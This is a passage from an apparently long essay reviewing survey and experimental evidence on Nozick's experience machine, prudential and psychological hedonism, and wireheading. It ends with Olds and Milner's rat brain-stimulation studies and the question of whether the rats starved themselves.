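In 2018, Guido Löhr used several versions of the machine to test whether philosophers follow the scenario's stipulations better than laypeople do. According to the encyclopedia, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality gave reasons that ignored or embellished the scenario, compared with 39 per cent of the laypeople. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". The philosophers were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople from one version to the next.

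Studies of other thought experiments suggest the same. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, in *Moral intuitions*, found that philosophers sometimes have different moral intuitions from other people, but their two experiments cast doubt on the idea that philosophers' intuitions are more reliable. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, describes work by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman on the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. The order and framing of the cases swayed philosophers as much as other academics, even when they had to wait and think before answering.

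Researchers still dispute whether philosophers' intuitions are more reliable than laypeople's. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Daily Nous, 2021) describes a study that compared the two groups on five biases because the question was "anything but settled". Earlier studies had tested only a handful of effects on philosophers. The groups are also hard to compare because philosophers have usually seen these cases before and may repeat a textbook answer, which would make their answers more consistent but not more accurate. The PhilPapers result is good evidence of what philosophers think, but it adds little to what the students' answers already show.

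### Asking people who are already inside

Many readers might refuse Nozick's offer simply because they already live in reality. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) reviews evidence of status quo bias in ordinary choices. In one experiment, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random as a reward, then let them swap. Only about 10 per cent did, although around half must have received the one they liked less. In a study of two groups of electricity customers, about 60 per cent of each group preferred the mixture of price and reliability that the researchers had marked as their current one, and only 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

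The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord recommend checking for this bias by reversing the choice. Adam Kolber had suggested a way to do this for the experience machine in 1994, which was to tell people that they are already in one and ask whether they would leave. Anyone who would refuse to enter because they value reality should also want to leave.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked groups of about 24 students whether they would leave an experience machine they were already connected to. In the best-known version, a stranger tells you that your brain was connected to the machine by mistake and that your whole life so far has been the product of a computer program. You can return to reality, where you are a prisoner in a maximum security prison, or stay connected and forget the conversation.

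Only 3 of the 24 students (13 per cent) chose reality in the version where their real life was in prison. On its own, this result is weak evidence of status quo bias, because a person can care a great deal about reality and still not want to live in a prison cell. Writers often compare the figure with Weijers's 84 per cent as if the starting point were the only difference, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it without mentioning the prison.

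De Brigard's version with a pleasant reality is more informative. In it, your real self is a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco, and half the students still chose to stay in the machine. Neither love of pleasure nor love of reality explains that very well, since the life in Monaco seems to offer plenty of both. In another version, students learned only that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, and 59 per cent stayed. The groups were so small that a result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true figure between about 30 and 70 per cent. Even 30 per cent would be surprising, though, if people mainly cared about contact with reality.

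De Brigard concludes that people are averse to abandoning the life they have been living, whether virtual or real, and that we should not read their refusals as evidence that they value reality. De Brigard's 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as a second explanation and discusses virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences.

Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard had not treated relationships and social standing the way Nozick did. Someone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone they know. Smith gave a similar scenario to people of varied backgrounds in two countries, stressing that they would have to start a new life in reality if they left, and 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine. Weijers grants that De Brigard's departure from Nozick may exaggerate the bias but thinks some of it would remain.

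Smith's point also gives a reason to doubt that "bias" is the right word. A student who stays with her simulated friends may be attached to those particular friends. This is closer to refusing to exchange your children for better-behaved ones than to keeping a mug because you already own it, and it isn't obviously irrational. But it doesn't restore Nozick's explanation, because the friends are not real.

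The best evidence that the starting point matters comes from comparing De Brigard's prison scenario with a study by Hindriks and Douven, which asked some people whether they would plug in to escape a future of almost exclusively unpleasant experiences. Buscicchi reports that 26 per cent would, about the same as the 29 per cent who accepted the ordinary offer to plug in. By contrast, seven-eighths of De Brigard's students would stay in a machine to avoid prison. Differences between the samples and the descriptions may explain part of this gap, but it is very large.

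### Choosing for a stranger

De Brigard's wording favours the machine in the same way that Nozick's favours reality. Weijers therefore looked for a neutral starting point. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Boris must now pick one for good, and he will forget choosing. Readers must assume that the machine always works, ignore any effects on his family and friends, and decide what is best for Boris himself.

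About 55 per cent of some 80 students chose the machine for him. In a sample this small, chance could easily have produced that majority from an even split, but the share is still far higher than the 16 per cent who accepted Nozick's offer.

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of workshop slides, breaks the difference into three steps:

- Clearing irrelevant factors out of the offer, while still making it to the reader, added 16 percentage points to the share choosing the machine.
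- Asking about a stranger instead of the reader added 12.
- Giving the stranger a past in both worlds, so that neither was the status quo, added another 12.

The steps add up to 40 points, slightly more than the 38 between the published percentages. Only the last step isolates the effect of the status quo, and the evidence for it is not strong. In an earlier run in 2011, with slightly different wording, 60 per cent of 124 students chose the machine for Boris when he had lived in both worlds, compared with 48 per cent of 93 students when he had not. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in that direction about one time in twenty.

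Some of the steps probably also did more than remove bias. The first probably did remove a lot of confusion. The second is harder to interpret, because distance may make people more impartial, but people also have ideals for themselves that they don't apply to strangers. A woman who loves dangerous climbing might advise a stranger to take up something safer, and neither judgement need be a mistake. In the third, Boris has a past in both worlds, but nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. This would sway even an unbiased person who gives some weight to pleasure.

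After all three changes, about 45 per cent of the students still chose reality, a little over half the original share. The unbiased share could be higher than 45 per cent if the changes did more than remove bias, or lower if some of the remaining students were still breaking the scenario's rules. Weijers concludes that the revised scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to well-being.

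### When the machine offers no extra pleasure

Choosing the machine doesn't show that someone cares only about pleasure. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone could think that reality is good in itself and still send Boris into the machine, because it offers so much more pleasure. De Brigard's results fit this view. Far more students said they would stay in the machine when their real life was in a prison than when it was in Monaco, as we would expect if people weigh pleasure against other things.

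Cosker-Rowland separated the two by rewriting the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Boris must start a new life, either in the machine or in the real world, or he will die. Of 81 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 73 chose the real life for him this time. Of the 8 who chose the machine, 7 had ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

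The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this study badly flawed because it did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Cosker-Rowland anticipated this objection and argued that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the boxes. Only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself.

This is a good answer to the suggestion that the respondents were really indifferent. It is less effective against Weijers and Nicholls's free-extra objection, since Boris gives up nothing to have reality. The written explanations suggest that most respondents had a firmer view than that, but we can't tell from the study how much pleasure they would have given up for reality. Some might have given up very little.

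Someone who turns down a great deal of pleasure for the sake of reality must value reality, but someone who accepts the pleasure may value reality too. The share of considered refusals in a survey is therefore a minimum for the share of people who value something besides pleasure. Cosker-Rowland's 90 per cent may be closer to that share than the 45 per cent who chose reality for Boris in Weijers's scenario.

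### Leaving family and friends behind

Weijers later tested how much people's ties to those they know keep them out of the machine. He asked 140 Americans, also recruited through Mechanical Turk, to imagine being offered, in 2062, a permanent place in an experience machine. Each machine serves one person, who meets nobody real but seems to meet "enhanced versions" of their favourite people. Life inside is vastly more enjoyable and free of health problems. Asked what would be best for themselves, ignoring the effects on others, 42 per cent chose the machine.

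Another 101 people read the same story, with the addition that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own and that the reader would have no further contact with them, either in reality or in a machine. This time 68 per cent accepted, so the share who stayed out fell from 58 to 32 per cent. Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable.

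One explanation is that many people care less about reality in general than about being with the particular people they love. If so, "contact with reality" is too abstract a description of what Nozick's readers want, and separating it into parts would give some support to the claim that people value several things. A hedonist can also explain the result, because staying out is much less pleasant if everyone you know has gone in. The addition therefore makes the machine look better even to someone who cares only about pleasure. A third possibility is that people in the first group were thinking of their duties to their families, although Weijers had told them not to.

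Weijers also found that people in the first group were more likely to say they would enter if they were interested in virtual reality, had felt depressed in the past week, or scored high on "closed-mindedness", which here included disliking questions with many possible answers. He warns that he tested many traits without correcting for the number, so some of these links may be due to chance. The link with depression makes sense, because someone whose real life contains little pleasure would give up less pleasure by leaving it.

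All these respondents lived in the United States, and most of the other surveys used students at English-speaking universities. Smith complained that students are not representative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the researchers wanted to test philosophers' use of intuitions, not to find out what humanity thinks. That is a fair defence of the original studies, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use their results to show what humans value.

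Nobody seems to have run an experience machine survey across a wide range of cultures. The nearest evidence comes from research led by Kuba Kryś at the Polish Academy of Sciences. According to Science in Poland, nearly 20,000 people in 61 countries reported the level of life satisfaction they considered ideal, and the ideal was higher in societies that were richer, more individualistic and more democratic. People in societies with a lower ideal might therefore be less tempted than Americans by a machine that maximises pleasure. This is only a guess, because life satisfaction is a judgement about how one's life is going, and someone can be satisfied with a life that contains little pleasure.

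### Pills and pure pleasure

The surveys discussed so far asked about simulated lives, whereas a wirehead has only the feeling of pleasure. Hindriks and Douven came closer to wireheading by replacing the machine with a pill. According to Buscicchi, participants imagined taking it every day for the rest of their lives, which would make their experiences "almost exclusively pleasurable" with no long-term harm to their health. Acceptance rose from 29 per cent for the machine to 53 per cent for the pill.

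Buscicchi argues that we should not compare the pill with the machine. Someone who takes the pill still sees the real world and lives among real people, but he could enjoy his father's funeral. The choice is therefore between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation, rather than between pleasure and reality.

This difference makes the result more useful for the question of wireheading. A pill that produces pleasure whatever else is happening is a mild form of wireheading, and about half the respondents would take it. That is a problem for writers who assume that most people would refuse. The 47 per cent who turned the pill down can't have done so to stay in contact with the world, because the pill would not have cut them off from it. Some may have distrusted the assurance about their health. Others may have thought that a person should sometimes be sad, which is a different value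 from the contact with the world that Nozick's machine takes away.

The pill leaves the rest of life in place, but an electrode producing overwhelming pleasure might not. In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) argues that every version of Nozick's machine is the wrong test of hedonism because they all offer more than pleasure. A person inside could still pursue truth, beauty or philosophy, so even a majority in favour of entering would not show that people are hedonists. Inglis surveyed reactions to the machine described in the previous section, which gives every sentient being constant bliss and nothing else, and reports that people widely rejected it.

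This is the closest thing to a survey about wireheading. However, Inglis's machine transforms the whole world, and a person might want bliss for themselves but think it wrong to impose it on everyone else. No survey appears to have asked people whether they would accept a lifetime of direct brain stimulation for themselves.

Asking people about simulated lives is a poor substitute for asking them about wireheading. People who would enter Nozick's machine could still refuse wireheading because it lacks variety. Others might stay out of the machine to be with their real children, but accept an electrode that left them able to raise those children.

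### What the refusals count against

The share of people who choose the machine, or the pill, depends heavily on what else is on offer:

| Choice | Who answered | Chose the machine or pill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For a stranger, with equal happiness in both lives | Online workers | 10% |
| "Would you enter?" | Philosophers | 13% |
| Nozick's 1974 offer | Students | 16% |
| Enter, to escape an unpleasant future | Hindriks and Douven's respondents | 26% |
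| Enter, with a clearer description | Online workers | 42% |
| Stay in, or become a millionaire in Monaco | Students | 50% |
| Take a pill and keep one's ordinary life | Hindriks and Douven's respondents | 53% |
| For a stranger who has lived in both worlds | Students | 55% |
| Enter, after family and friends have done so | Online workers | 68% |
| Stay in, or go to prison | Students | 87% |

A single refusal that had nothing to do with pleasure or pain would refute psychological hedonism. Even in a scenario where their family and friends had gone, 32 per cent of Weijers's online respondents thought it best to stay out of the machine. A psychological hedonist has to hold that each of them misunderstood the offer, dreaded it, expected it to be less pleasant than Weijers had told them, or would not act on the answer they gave. That is a lot to claim about a third of a sample, but the surveys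 don't rule it out.

The last possibility is a real weakness in the evidence. Weijers asked what would be best for the respondents, but people do not always do what they think is best for them. The question about Boris is even further from the respondents' own motives. De Brigard asked people what they would choose, but they knew their choice would have no effect. Smith doubted that anyone filling in a questionnaire can take on the state of mind of a person who really faces such a decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a calm respondent is likely to judge more rationally. Calm may well help people judge what is good for them, but it does not help researchers find out what would motivate them if the machine were real, since fear might then be one of their motives.

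Status quo bias does little to support psychological hedonism. If half of De Brigard's students really would turn down Monaco because they were attached to the life they had, their motive would be that attachment, however irrational, rather than pleasure. A hedonist would need separate evidence to show that they refused because they dreaded the move.

Bias matters much more for prudential hedonism. The argument against that view treats people's judgements as evidence of what is good for them, and a judgement that changes with the starting point is poor evidence. But even unbiased surveys would not show whether prudential hedonism is true, because it doesn't predict how people will answer. If 45 per cent of students think that reality is better for Boris and 55 per cent think that the machine is, at least one group is wrong about him, and the size of each group doesn't show which.

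## Choices with real stakes and trade-offs against happiness

People who refuse an imaginary machine lose nothing by refusing it. Economists generally prefer to observe choices in which people give something up, and they treat one option as better for a person than another if the person would choose it. This method, called revealed preference, has difficulty answering the question Nozick raised. Suppose a government takes $100 in tax from John to help families after a flood. John would gladly have paid if he had known about the flood, but he never hears of it. Offering John the choice cannot show whether the spending makes him better off, because the offer would tell him about the flood.

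The example comes from *Red or Blue Pill?* (Arrieta and Bolte, 2023), the registered plan for an experiment that avoids the difficulty by letting someone else choose.

### Paying for something Alex will never know

Participants in the experiment choose for another participant, Alex, who will receive two economics books by Paul Milgrom and Al Roth. One set of the books contains handwritten notes from Milgrom and Roth to Alex, and the other contains fake notes that neither Alex nor anyone else can tell from real ones. The participants know that Alex prefers the originals. He will also get a surprise bonus, and they decide how much of it he should lose to have the originals.

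They do this by answering twelve questions. The first is a choice between the originals plus $1 and the fakes alone, and the last is a choice between the originals alone and the fakes plus $50. Someone who picks the originals over the fakes plus $5, but switches when the fakes come with $7, values the originals at $5 to $7 of Alex's money. Everyone answers both for a case in which Alex learns which set he got and for one in which he never does.

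If Alex never finds out, the originals can't give him more pleasure than the fakes, but extra money probably can. A participant who thinks only feelings matter to Alex's welfare should therefore choose the money. This is an advantage over Cosker-Rowland's question about Boris, who could have a real life without giving anything up.

In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, the abstract of a talk on the results, Arrieta Zefferino reports that 42 per cent of participants treated welfare as independent of what Alex believes. Another 22 per cent treated it as depending only on his beliefs, and 29 per cent cared about both beliefs and reality. The remaining 7 per cent fit none of these descriptions. The plan was to recruit 1,500 people through Prolific, an online research platform.

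So about 71 per cent gave some weight to a fact that would never affect Alex's experience. A mental state theory would have to explain away a large share of the responses, although the percentages don't show how many dollars people gave up.

The answer given by the 42 per cent is a little odd. Taken literally, it means that Alex gains nothing from knowing the notes are real, even though most people would enjoy knowing it. Some of them may have followed a simple rule, such as giving people what they ask for, without thinking about how well off Alex would be.

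Arrieta and Bolte also planned to vary how likely Alex thinks it is that he has the originals. If he is confident that he has them, giving him the originals satisfies his preference and makes his belief true. If he thinks he has the fakes, giving him the originals still satisfies his preference but makes his belief false. Comparing the two cases shows whether participants care about accuracy in itself, and the average participant did.

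The design assumes that people choose for others as they would for themselves, but there is evidence against this. Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026), in *I Choose For You*, made participants bear a cost when they chose for someone else. The most common pattern was to be more cautious about risk and more impatient when choosing for the other person than for oneself. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, let participants decide which payments and payment dates another person could choose from. Participants often removed the impatient options, as if they wanted the other person to live up to the participants' own ideals. Someone who admires authenticity might likewise impose it on Alex at his expense. Alex's stated preference for the originals reduces this worry, but he never says how much money he would give up for them.

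The experiment also provides little evidence about psychological hedonism, because a participant might feel uncomfortable about passing a fake off on a stranger and use the stranger's bonus to avoid that discomfort.

### Choosing one thing and expecting to be happier with another

Many economists use happiness surveys as a substitute for data on what people would choose, which makes sense only if people choose what they think will make them happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested this assumption with ordinary decisions, partly because philosophers had concentrated on extreme cases like Nozick's machine.

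People can choose something other than what they expect to make them happier, and they often predict their feelings badly. Someone who takes a job and is miserable in it may still have been pursuing happiness. But if they expected to be happier in another job, a bad prediction doesn't explain their choice. Benjamin and colleagues therefore asked people both what they would choose and which option they expected to make them happier.

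Their 2,699 respondents were 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 American adults reached by telephone and 633 Cornell students. In one scenario, a job pays $80,000 and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 and allows six. Across all the scenarios, people's choices matched their predictions 83 per cent of the time. The exceptions mostly ran in one direction:

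| Who answered | Expected to be happier with | But chose | Share | Share doing the reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National sample | More sleep | More pay | 7% | 1% |
| Denver patients | More sleep | More pay | 12% | 1% |
| Students | More sleep | More pay | 23% | 1% |
| Students | Following a passion | A practical career | 35% | 3% |
| Students | A sociable college | A highly selective college | 22% | 3% |
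| Students | Going home for Thanksgiving | Saving the airfare | 12% | 5% |
| Students | An apple | An orange | 3% | 2% |

The student figures exclude students who expected to be equally happy either way. The choice between an apple and an orange was a check on the method, since it is hard to see what anyone would want from either besides enjoyment. If careless answers alone explained the gaps in the other choices, a similar gap should have appeared here too.

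Asking about only one level of income also misses some people who would give up happiness at another. Some of the Denver patients chose between leaving a legacy and earning more, at three levels of income. Among those whose answers changed consistently with income, 22 per cent chose against their predicted happiness at one level or more, compared with an average of 12 per cent at any single level.

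Happiness was still by far the best predictor of choice. It alone accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the students' choices, and adding eleven other aspects of life raised this only to 41 per cent. In the combined analysis, a one-point rise in expected happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a 0.46-point rise in preference for an option. The figure was 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and for family happiness, and 0.06 for social status. These other figures are small, but they would be zero if psychological hedonism were true and the analysis fully accounted for the students' own pleasure.

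A hedonist can reply that the happiness question didn't fully capture the pleasure and displeasure people expected. Someone might enjoy feeling important, or dread feeling like a failure, without counting either under "a happier life as a whole". When the Denver survey asked about satisfaction with life, choices went against predictions 11 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent when it asked about happiness. The lower figure doesn't help the hedonist much, because a person can be satisfied with a life for reasons other than how it feels. But the ratings may still miss some pleasures, and this is probably the best hedonist reply to the study.

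It is less plausible that the respondents made mistakes. Only 7 per cent of the students said that any choice they had made against their predicted happiness was a mistake, although 23 per cent thought they might regret one. The researchers also asked people what they would *want* themselves to choose, in case some were predicting a failure of self-control. The two answers differed in 28 per cent of cases, but excluding them did not change the main conclusions.

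The decisions were still hypothetical, and some students said they were giving up happiness now for success later, which might also make them happy. Benjamin and the same three colleagues addressed both problems in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). American medical students rank the hospital training programmes they want to enter, and a central matching system uses the rankings to decide where they will spend the next three to seven years. Students have months to think about their rankings, and the system gives them little reason to misreport what they want.

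The researchers surveyed 561 students after they had submitted their rankings but before they knew the results. Each student rated their top four programmes on nine features, such as prestige and stress, and predicted how happy and how satisfied with life each programme would make them. When the researchers compared two programmes at a time, the predictions often agreed with the rankings, but prestige and the wishes of the student's partner counted for more in the rankings than in the predictions, and social life counted for less.

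Students also predicted their happiness in four periods that together covered the rest of their lives. Even combined, these forecasts matched the trade-offs in the students' rankings less well than a single question about life satisfaction did. So it isn't enough for a hedonist to say that ambitious students expect to be happier later. Someone who thinks that people value happiness in general, not only their own, can explain the weight on a partner's wishes more easily than the weight on prestige, since a student may care about the partner's happiness.

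The evidence on meaning is less consistent. In the 2012 survey, including a sense of purpose improved the explanation of people's choices, but whether life would feel worthwhile during the training counted for less in the medical students' rankings than in their predicted well-being. We can be more confident that people give up happiness for other things than about what those things are.

Chasing prestige may be a mistake, since some psychologists think that people give too much weight to money and other measurable advantages when they choose, and too little to how they will feel. *How are preferences revealed* lists five warning signs that a choice may not reflect a person's real interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing and consequences spread over time. The medical students faced at least two of these, because they had never done the training and its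 effects would last for years. Wireheading would raise the same concerns more acutely, since hardly anyone has tried anything like it.

Like status quo bias, mistakes of this kind weaken the case against prudential hedonism. They do little to defend psychological hedonism, because a student who knowingly gives up happiness for prestige wants prestige, whether or not the choice is wise.

### Happiness against health, family and freedom

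Choices that make people give up some of one good for more of another are more informative than lists like Frankena's about whether people have many terminal values. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014) studied such choices across 136 aspects of well-being. They had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of bundles, each with different changes in several aspects, and estimated how much people valued a small improvement in each aspect relative to the others. Family, health, security, values and freedom had high weights, as did happiness and life satisfaction.

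This is good evidence that people give serious weight to things other than happiness in their stated preferences. It doesn't show that there are 136 terminal values, or even seven, since people may want security because they expect to be frightened without it, and some aspects overlap. A much shorter list might reproduce the same choices, but that is a separate, statistical question.

Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, studied how nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States weigh happiness against income, physical health, family, career success and education. They found that people do trade happiness against these other things, but prefer every type of happiness to all of them except health. Participants also preferred feeling good to being satisfied with life or finding it meaningful.

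That last result is compatible with the finding that life satisfaction predicts choices better than happiness does. When people judge how satisfied they would be with a life, they can take into account money, status and anything else they want from it. Their judgement should therefore track their choices closely, even if they don't want the satisfaction itself more than they want to feel good.

Health is a doubtful counterexample to hedonism because ill health brings pain and often an early death, and a respondent may have imagined both even if the survey described someone who was ill but happy. Preferences for money, at least among the rich, are harder for a hedonist to explain. LSE's *Would you choose to be happy*, a summary of the study, notes that richer people generally preferred money to happiness. It speculates that people who got rich and were disappointed may find it easier to decide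 that happiness doesn't matter than to question their goal.

Freedom is a better test, because Yudkowsky and others list it as a terminal value. In a small pilot, Benjamin and colleagues asked Cornell students to compare a world in which women had gained political and economic freedoms with one in which they had not. Among students who chose the world where they expected to be less happy, more chose the freer world than the other. Those who chose the freer world may have done so for the sake of justice or other women rather than their own freedom, but none of these reasons is their own happiness.

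### If people care only about mental states

In all these studies, a person could give up happiness and still care only about their own experiences, if they wanted experiences other than happiness. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, build a method on this idea. They assume that people are "mental statists", whose basic desires all concern their own inner sensations, and describe each option by the bundle of mental states it would produce.

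Their reason is that making a choice can itself feel good or bad. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She splits it equally because she would feel guilty doing anything else, but she would love someone to take the decision away and give her all the money. It doesn't help to let her hand the decision to someone who will do that, because she would feel guilty about handing it over.

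Let Norma's well-being be *U*(*X*, *x*), where *X* is the set of options she has and *x* is the one she takes. Her choices show only which *x* is best for a given *X*. Now add to *U* any quantity *W*(*X*) that depends on the set alone. This changes the value of every option in a set by the same amount, so she makes the same choices, but the difference in her well-being between one set and another could be anything. Her choices alone therefore cannot show whether she would be better off if somebody else decided.

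In an online experiment by Bernheim and colleagues, participants divided small sums with a partner. For example, they could take $2 and give the partner 50 cents, or take $4 and give the partner nothing. In other rounds a computer imposed the division. Participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, sense of fairness, sense of unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction under each option. The researchers estimated from the choices how much weight people put on each rating, then used those weights to compare the divisions people chose with those the computer chose.

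People were better off with a given division when the computer imposed it without revealing the alternative. The difference was larger for selfish divisions, as it would be for Norma. The other ratings helped predict choices even after the researchers controlled for happiness and satisfaction, so neither measure captured everything participants wanted to feel.

If this is right, someone could refuse ordinary wireheading because they want feelings such as pride and the sense of having been fair. If they wanted those feelings for their own sake, they would have several terminal values, all of them mental states, and a more sophisticated electrode could satisfy them all.

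But we can't tell from the experiment whether people are mental statists. Participants who chose for themselves knew how much their partner would get, so the facts and their feelings about the facts always changed together. Someone who cared about the partner's money and someone who cared only about avoiding guilt could have given the same answers. Arrieta and Bolte separated the facts from feelings about them by keeping Alex ignorant, and most of their participants did not behave as if only mental states mattered. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out people caring about facts they will never learn, and that Nozick's example makes this contentious. Bolte also lists a paper with Arrieta and Bernheim on the welfare costs of false beliefs.

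Norma's problem affects the wirehead argument whether or not the assumption holds. Someone might refuse the electrode because they would be ashamed to choose it, but be glad if a surgeon implanted it without asking. Their refusal would then be a poor guide to how well life with the electrode would suit them. But shame would be a strange reason for a convinced hedonist to refuse, because the current would presumably overwhelm it within seconds.

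## Brain stimulation in animals and patients

Nobody in those surveys and experiments had ever received electrical stimulation of the brain's reward system. Rats and a few patients have, and some of them kept pressing the switch for hours and neglected almost everything else. This is a problem for anyone who cites people's refusals as evidence, because if those who have tried the stimulation want little besides more of it, people who turn it down may not know what they are missing.

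### Olds and Milner's experiment

In 1953 the psychologist James Olds arrived at McGill University with hardly any experience of brain surgery, and Peter Milner, a graduate student, taught him to implant electrodes. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, recounts that they were aiming at a region of the midbrain, but Olds's first electrode ended up much further forward. The rat died before they had finished testing it and they could not recover its brain, so they had only an X-ray to show where the electrode had gone.

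Olds gave a rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to one corner of a large box. It kept going back there, according to his 1956 account, which Thompson (1999) reprints in *James Olds*. The next day Olds shocked it for each step towards a different corner, and within five minutes it was there. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. He gave it the current halfway along the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there, without going on to the food.

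Olds and Milner used a lever to measure how much a rat wanted the current. The rat was alone in a small box, and pressing the lever closed a circuit that sent a weak alternating current through the tip of the electrode in its brain. It got nothing else for pressing. The experimenters counted the presses first with the current connected and then with it disconnected.

The first rat in this box learned to press the lever in two to five minutes. It then pressed about once every five seconds, receiving about a second of current each time. When Olds turned off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. One shock given without a press started it pressing again, and Olds could repeat the cycle as often as he liked.

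In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) reported the effect at several sites. At first it seemed strongest in the septal area, towards the front of the brain, but Olds later found much higher rates of lever pressing further back. According to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook figure based on Olds's 1956 article, rats pressed the lever up to 5,000 times an hour, and some went on for 24 hours without rest.

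The rate depended very much on where the electrode was. These are the figures from Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*:

| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
| --- | --- |
| Part of the midbrain tegmentum | up to 7,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | often about 5,000 |
| Preoptic area | about 3,000 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Anterior forebrain | about 200 |
| Any site with no current, after the first hour | 5 or fewer |

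In an early experiment, Olds placed 76 electrodes roughly at random through the middle and front of rats' brains. The rats pressed a lever for the current at 36 of these points, fewer than half. They avoided it at 11 and were indifferent to it at the other 29.

The apparatus also explains some of the frenzied pressing. In the 1958 experiments, each press delivered at most half a second of current, however long the rat held the pedal down. To keep the current on continuously, a rat would have had to press 7,200 times an hour, close to the highest rate Olds recorded. A person with an ordinary on-off switch could get continuous current by pressing once.

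Some psychologists suspected that the rats were not seeking the current. It might have just made them agitated, in a box where any movement was likely to hit the large pedal, or each shock might have left an unpleasant itch that the next one relieved. Olds tested this by making rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run each day came a full day after their last shock. This run took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, about 50 on the second, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth. Agitation would not explain how the rats learned the route, and an itch probably would not have lasted from the previous day.

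### What the rats would put up with

Olds also tested how much pain a rat would accept for brain stimulation. He put a lever at each end of a box, with an electrified grid between them. After three stimulations at one end, the rat had to cross the grid to get three more at the other. Olds increased the shock to its feet until it would no longer cross. Healthy, well-fed rats endured stronger shocks for stimulation than rats deprived of food for 24 hours did for a meal. Olds put the ratio at four to one in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (Caltech, 1970). In other experiments, rats pressed one pedal as many as 100 times to get access to a second pedal that delivered the stimulation.

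These rats wanted the current very badly, but they did not want nothing else. A strong enough shock stopped them.

Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus usually kept pressing a lever for stimulation until they were exhausted. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Some rats with electrodes further forward in the brain had enough after a limited amount of stimulation. One pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for only an hour a day, but made only about 1,000 presses in total when it had the lever for a whole day.

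Rats also did not always want the strongest current they could get. Purdue Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* describes two rats with two levers that delivered the same brief pulses. One lever also raised the current slightly for next time, and the other lowered it. Each rat switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range for hours. Two rats are a small sample, but a rat that only wanted more current would have had no reason to press the lever that lowered it.

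The rats in most of these stimulation experiments had little else to do. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues reported that rats trained to take methamphetamine or heroin usually chose another rat's company over the drug when they could have only one. Venniro's experiments used drugs rather than electrodes, but they suggest that how compulsive an animal looks depends partly on its alternatives.

### Whether rats starve themselves

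The widely known claim that a rat with an electrode in its pleasure centre will starve to death comes partly from Olds. He described rats that had 45 minutes a day to eat, just long enough to stay healthy. When he offered them electrical stimulation during the same 45 minutes, they gave up food almost completely and, he wrote, would have died if he had not stepped in.

The feeding schedule matters because a rat that spends 45 minutes at the stimulation lever loses a whole day's food. If food were always available, the rat could press the lever for an hour and eat afterwards.

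Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, ran the most careful of these tests. They implanted electrodes in 22 rats and excluded six that showed little interest in the current. The other 16 got all their water, and later all their food, by pressing a lever in a daily half-hour session. Then for four days a second lever on the opposite wall delivered the current. Eight rats almost entirely neglected water, and the same eight neglected food, while the other eight kept eating and drinking at a steady rate.

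Electrode placement seems to explain the difference. Seven of the eight rats that went without food had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres running through the hypothalamus, and none of the other rats did. The rats that went without food had also pressed faster for the current before they had to choose between the two.

Rossi and Stutz also ruled out the idea that the current takes away hunger. They recorded when each rat had stimulated itself, then gave it the same pattern of stimulation while only the food lever was working. The rats ate as much as before. The current had not reduced their appetite, so they had gone without food because they preferred the lever that delivered the current.

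In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy tested ten rats with hypothalamic electrodes, and six "essentially ignored food", according to the abstract quoted on Skeptics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The abstract refers to the other four as "surviving", so some of the six may well have died, although another contributor to the site insists that no rat was ever allowed to die. According to the same answer, rats on restricted feeding have also died in surprising numbers when they had only a running wheel. Those deaths don't show that running is the only thing a rat values, so deaths in the 1965 experiment would not show that about brain stimulation.

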